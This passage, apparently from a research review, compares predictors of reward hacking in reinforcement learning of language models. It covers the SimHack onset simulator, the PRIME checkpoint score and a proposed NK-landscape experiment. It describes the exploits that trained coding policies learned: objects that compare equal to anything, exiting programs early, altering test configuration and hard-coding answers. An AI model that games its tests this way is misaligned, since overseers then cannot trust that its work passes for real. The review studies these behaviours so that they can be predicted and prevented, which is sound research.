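Δ is the change in log-odds since the start for one problem and one behaviour, and η follows the learning rate. The term b changes Δ directly, and A strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch and on how strongly each problem influences the others, which SimHack learns from a few real runs.

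Suppose a model hacks a problem 1% of the time and never solves it correctly. The log-odds of a hack must rise by 4.6 for the hack rate to reach 50%. If η = 1, b = 0.05 and A = 0, this takes 92 steps. Raising A to 0.02 reduces this to 53 steps, because earlier progress then speeds up later progress.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model, and compared each prediction with the median onset in five real runs of that recipe.

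| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

One recipe, with the lowest learning rate, shows no error for either method, probably because none of its runs reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack is still clearly more accurate. The second error shows how much onset varies by chance, since even a designer who trains five times on the exact recipe will typically misjudge the median onset of the next five runs by about a quarter.

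SimHack also takes little compute when comparing many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. The method also samples about a million answers from the untrained policy, but recipes with the same starting model can share them.

Deng and colleagues then designed several problem orderings by hand to delay hacking, used the SimHack simulator to pick four, and tested those in real runs. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the policies solved 4.7% more problems honestly before it began, in relative terms. This shows that problem order strongly affects when hacking begins, but it is weaker evidence for the simulator's value, because the comparison left out the hand-designed orderings that were not picked. Across all eight orderings tested, the predicted and real onset of hacking had a rank correlation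 of 0.79.

Sampling more answers per problem and starting with easy problems, both common training choices, made hacking start earlier. Sampling more answers probably did so because it finds rare hacks sooner. Starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for the end, when correct answers are scarce and offer hacks little competition. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that policies exploited their judge on hard problems.

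The predictions only cover loopholes the designer already knows about. SimHack needs a detector that labels hacks, reference runs in which they occur, and the same pool of problems. Deng and colleagues fitted a separate simulator for the weaker check on printed examples. They used only Qwen3 models. EleutherAI found that hacking spreads from one problem to another much more readily in GPT-OSS than in Qwen3, and this spread is what the simulator learns from its reference runs.

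### When the initial hacking rate misleads

Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's result that planted words mostly spread sooner if they were more common at the start. Several differences between the experiments can explain this.

Prime Intellect changed only the word between those runs, so little except the base rate could affect the timing. Deng and colleagues changed the training recipe, and when the same starting policy reaches onset at different steps under different recipes, its initial hacking rate can't explain the difference.

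A story with the planted word scored higher than the same story without it, no matter how good the story was. But in the coding runs, a hack earned the same reward as a correct program, so it had little or no advantage on problems that the policy usually solved.

An overall hacking rate can also count the wrong behaviour. In the runs with printed examples, most of the programs that passed only those examples contained ordinary mistakes. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually took over. One returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid and zero for most other inputs. The base rate of hard-coding would be more informative than the combined rate, but a designer would first have to know to count it separately.

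So base rates remain useful for comparing specific behaviours under one recipe. SimHack starts from the base rates for each problem and adds the effects of competition, chance and spread between problems.

### Warnings from early checkpoints

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) waited until training had begun and then questioned the model about its tests. Most of their experiments used a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained on programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could pass the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program early or altering the test configuration.

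At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other models graded the replies from 0 to 5. A checkpoint's score is the share of programs on which all three replies got at least 4. The researchers call the ability this score measures PRIME (unrelated to the company Prime Intellect).

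The model became able to judge correctness around step 27, to predict what the tests accept around step 47, and to explain the exploit around step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before that.

The score also helps predict later hacking among checkpoints that would look similar to a designer who tracked only hacks. Among checkpoints where under 5% of answers were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high.

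However, this score gives a warning during training, not a prediction before it. It passed its threshold at step 124, three-quarters of the way to sustained hacking, and Beigi and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the runs. When they switched a trained model to random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 towards an honest baseline of about 0.15. The high score therefore depends on a consistent reward, and a low score before training doesn't mean that the reward is safe.

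A high score doesn't guarantee hacking either. When the researchers switched from the flawed tests to the complete ones, hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. A high score indicates that the model can exploit the tests, but whether training makes it do so depends on the reward.

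A similar check before training could ask the model to find hacks. This would measure only its ability to find them, which did not explain the difference between EleutherAI's Qwen and GPT-OSS models.

### What each predictor needs

| Information needed | Predictor | Which dimension? | Whether hacking occurs? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Ruggedness | No | Untested | Untested |
| Reward and designer's priorities | Distortion index | In theory | No | No |
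| Reward and untrained policy | Reward variance | No | No | Speed of learning only |
| Reward and untrained policy | Base rate and pay times variation | Yes, among known behaviours | Partly | Roughly, within one recipe |
| Reward, untrained policy and chosen edits | Edit test | Yes, among the edits tried | Partly | No |
| Reward, untrained policy and trusted verdicts | Joint disagreement | Should, but untested | Untested | No |
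| Reward, attacker and reference solutions | Loophole audit | Finds examples | Only whether a hack is within reach | No |
| Small reference runs and a hack detector | SimHack | No | Yes, for a known loophole | Yes |
| Early checkpoints and known hacks | PRIME score | No | Yes | About 40 steps ahead |

A prediction should account for the untrained policy because the same reward error can affect different policies differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a reward that wrongly gives a mediocre answer a low score can lead training to the best answer faster than the true reward does. Under the true reward, training can stall at the mediocre answer, and the delay is longer when the untrained policy is less likely to produce the best answer.

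*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simple form of training, in which the policy imitates its own successful attempts. Success can mean success on the proxy R or on the true value V. For a single decision, the gain in V from imitating proxy successes, divided by the gain from imitating true successes, is

(relative spread for R / relative spread for V) × correlation

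The relative spread is the standard deviation of the chance of success across the policy's possible actions, divided by the mean chance. The correlation is between the actions' effects on R and on V. If the relative spread is twice as large for R as for V and the correlation is 0.6, imitating proxy successes raises V 1.2 times as much as imitating successes on V. If the correlation is negative, imitating proxy successes lowers V. The formula requires no ruggedness statistic, but it covers only one round of imitation, and interactions could matter in later rounds.

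### An experiment to compare them

The existing data are not enough to tell whether ruggedness helps predict reward hacking. Deng and colleagues varied the training recipe widely but used only two loopholes, and the medical rubric experiments compared only a few rewards. A proper test would compare many rewards under one training recipe, in a setting where the researchers know the true value exactly.

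Ruggedness could add information that a test of single edits misses, as the coding example with two choices shows. For the policy that starts by solving half its tasks, special-casing initially raises both the additive and the interacting reward, so a test that makes one edit at a time would flag both. But only the additive reward leaves the policy special-casing at the end, because special-casing lowers the interacting reward once the policy solves most tasks. The sign of an interaction and where it occurs may therefore predict reward hacking better than a single ruggedness score.

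Planted words would make a first version cheap:

1. Choose ten words with base rates from under 1% to over 80% in a small model's stories. Each story then has one of 1,024 combinations of words present or absent.
2. Build 60 rewards as NK landscapes over these combinations, with K set to 0, 2 or 5. For each reward R, draw several versions of the true value V with different correlations to R.
3. Calculate the ruggedness of each R, the interaction between each pair of words, and each word's joint disagreement with each V.
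4. Sample several thousand stories from the untrained model. Record the base rates, the reward variance, the push on each word and the gain that the imitation formula predicts. Publish all the predictions before training.
5. Train five times on each reward with the same recipe. Record which words spread, when each one reaches half the stories, and how V changes.
6. Fit the predictors on half the rewards and test them on the other half. Start with base rates, pushes and reward variance, then add ruggedness, pair interactions and joint disagreement one at a time.

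Training never uses V, so researchers can score the same run against several versions of V. Ruggedness is the same for every version, so it cannot predict any difference in hacking between them. At Prime Intellect's figures of $0.64 and half an hour per run, the 300 runs would cost $192 and take 150 hours of computing time.

The comparison in step 6 has to include reward variance from the start, because K can change the variance of the reward across the policy's stories. That change alone might make training on a rugged reward slower or faster. The third claim of the original hypothesis would gain support only if adding ruggedness to the simpler measures improved predictions for new rewards.

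Words are a crude stand-in for real hacks, which may take several steps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers a way to test such hacks by wrapping an existing task in a layer that adds actions, including planted exploits. A program can then check with certainty whether the agent used an exploit. Researchers could place the same exploit one step away in some versions and five steps away in others, while keeping the honest solution unchanged. This would directly test the assumption the date example relied on, that the shortcut is closer than the repair.
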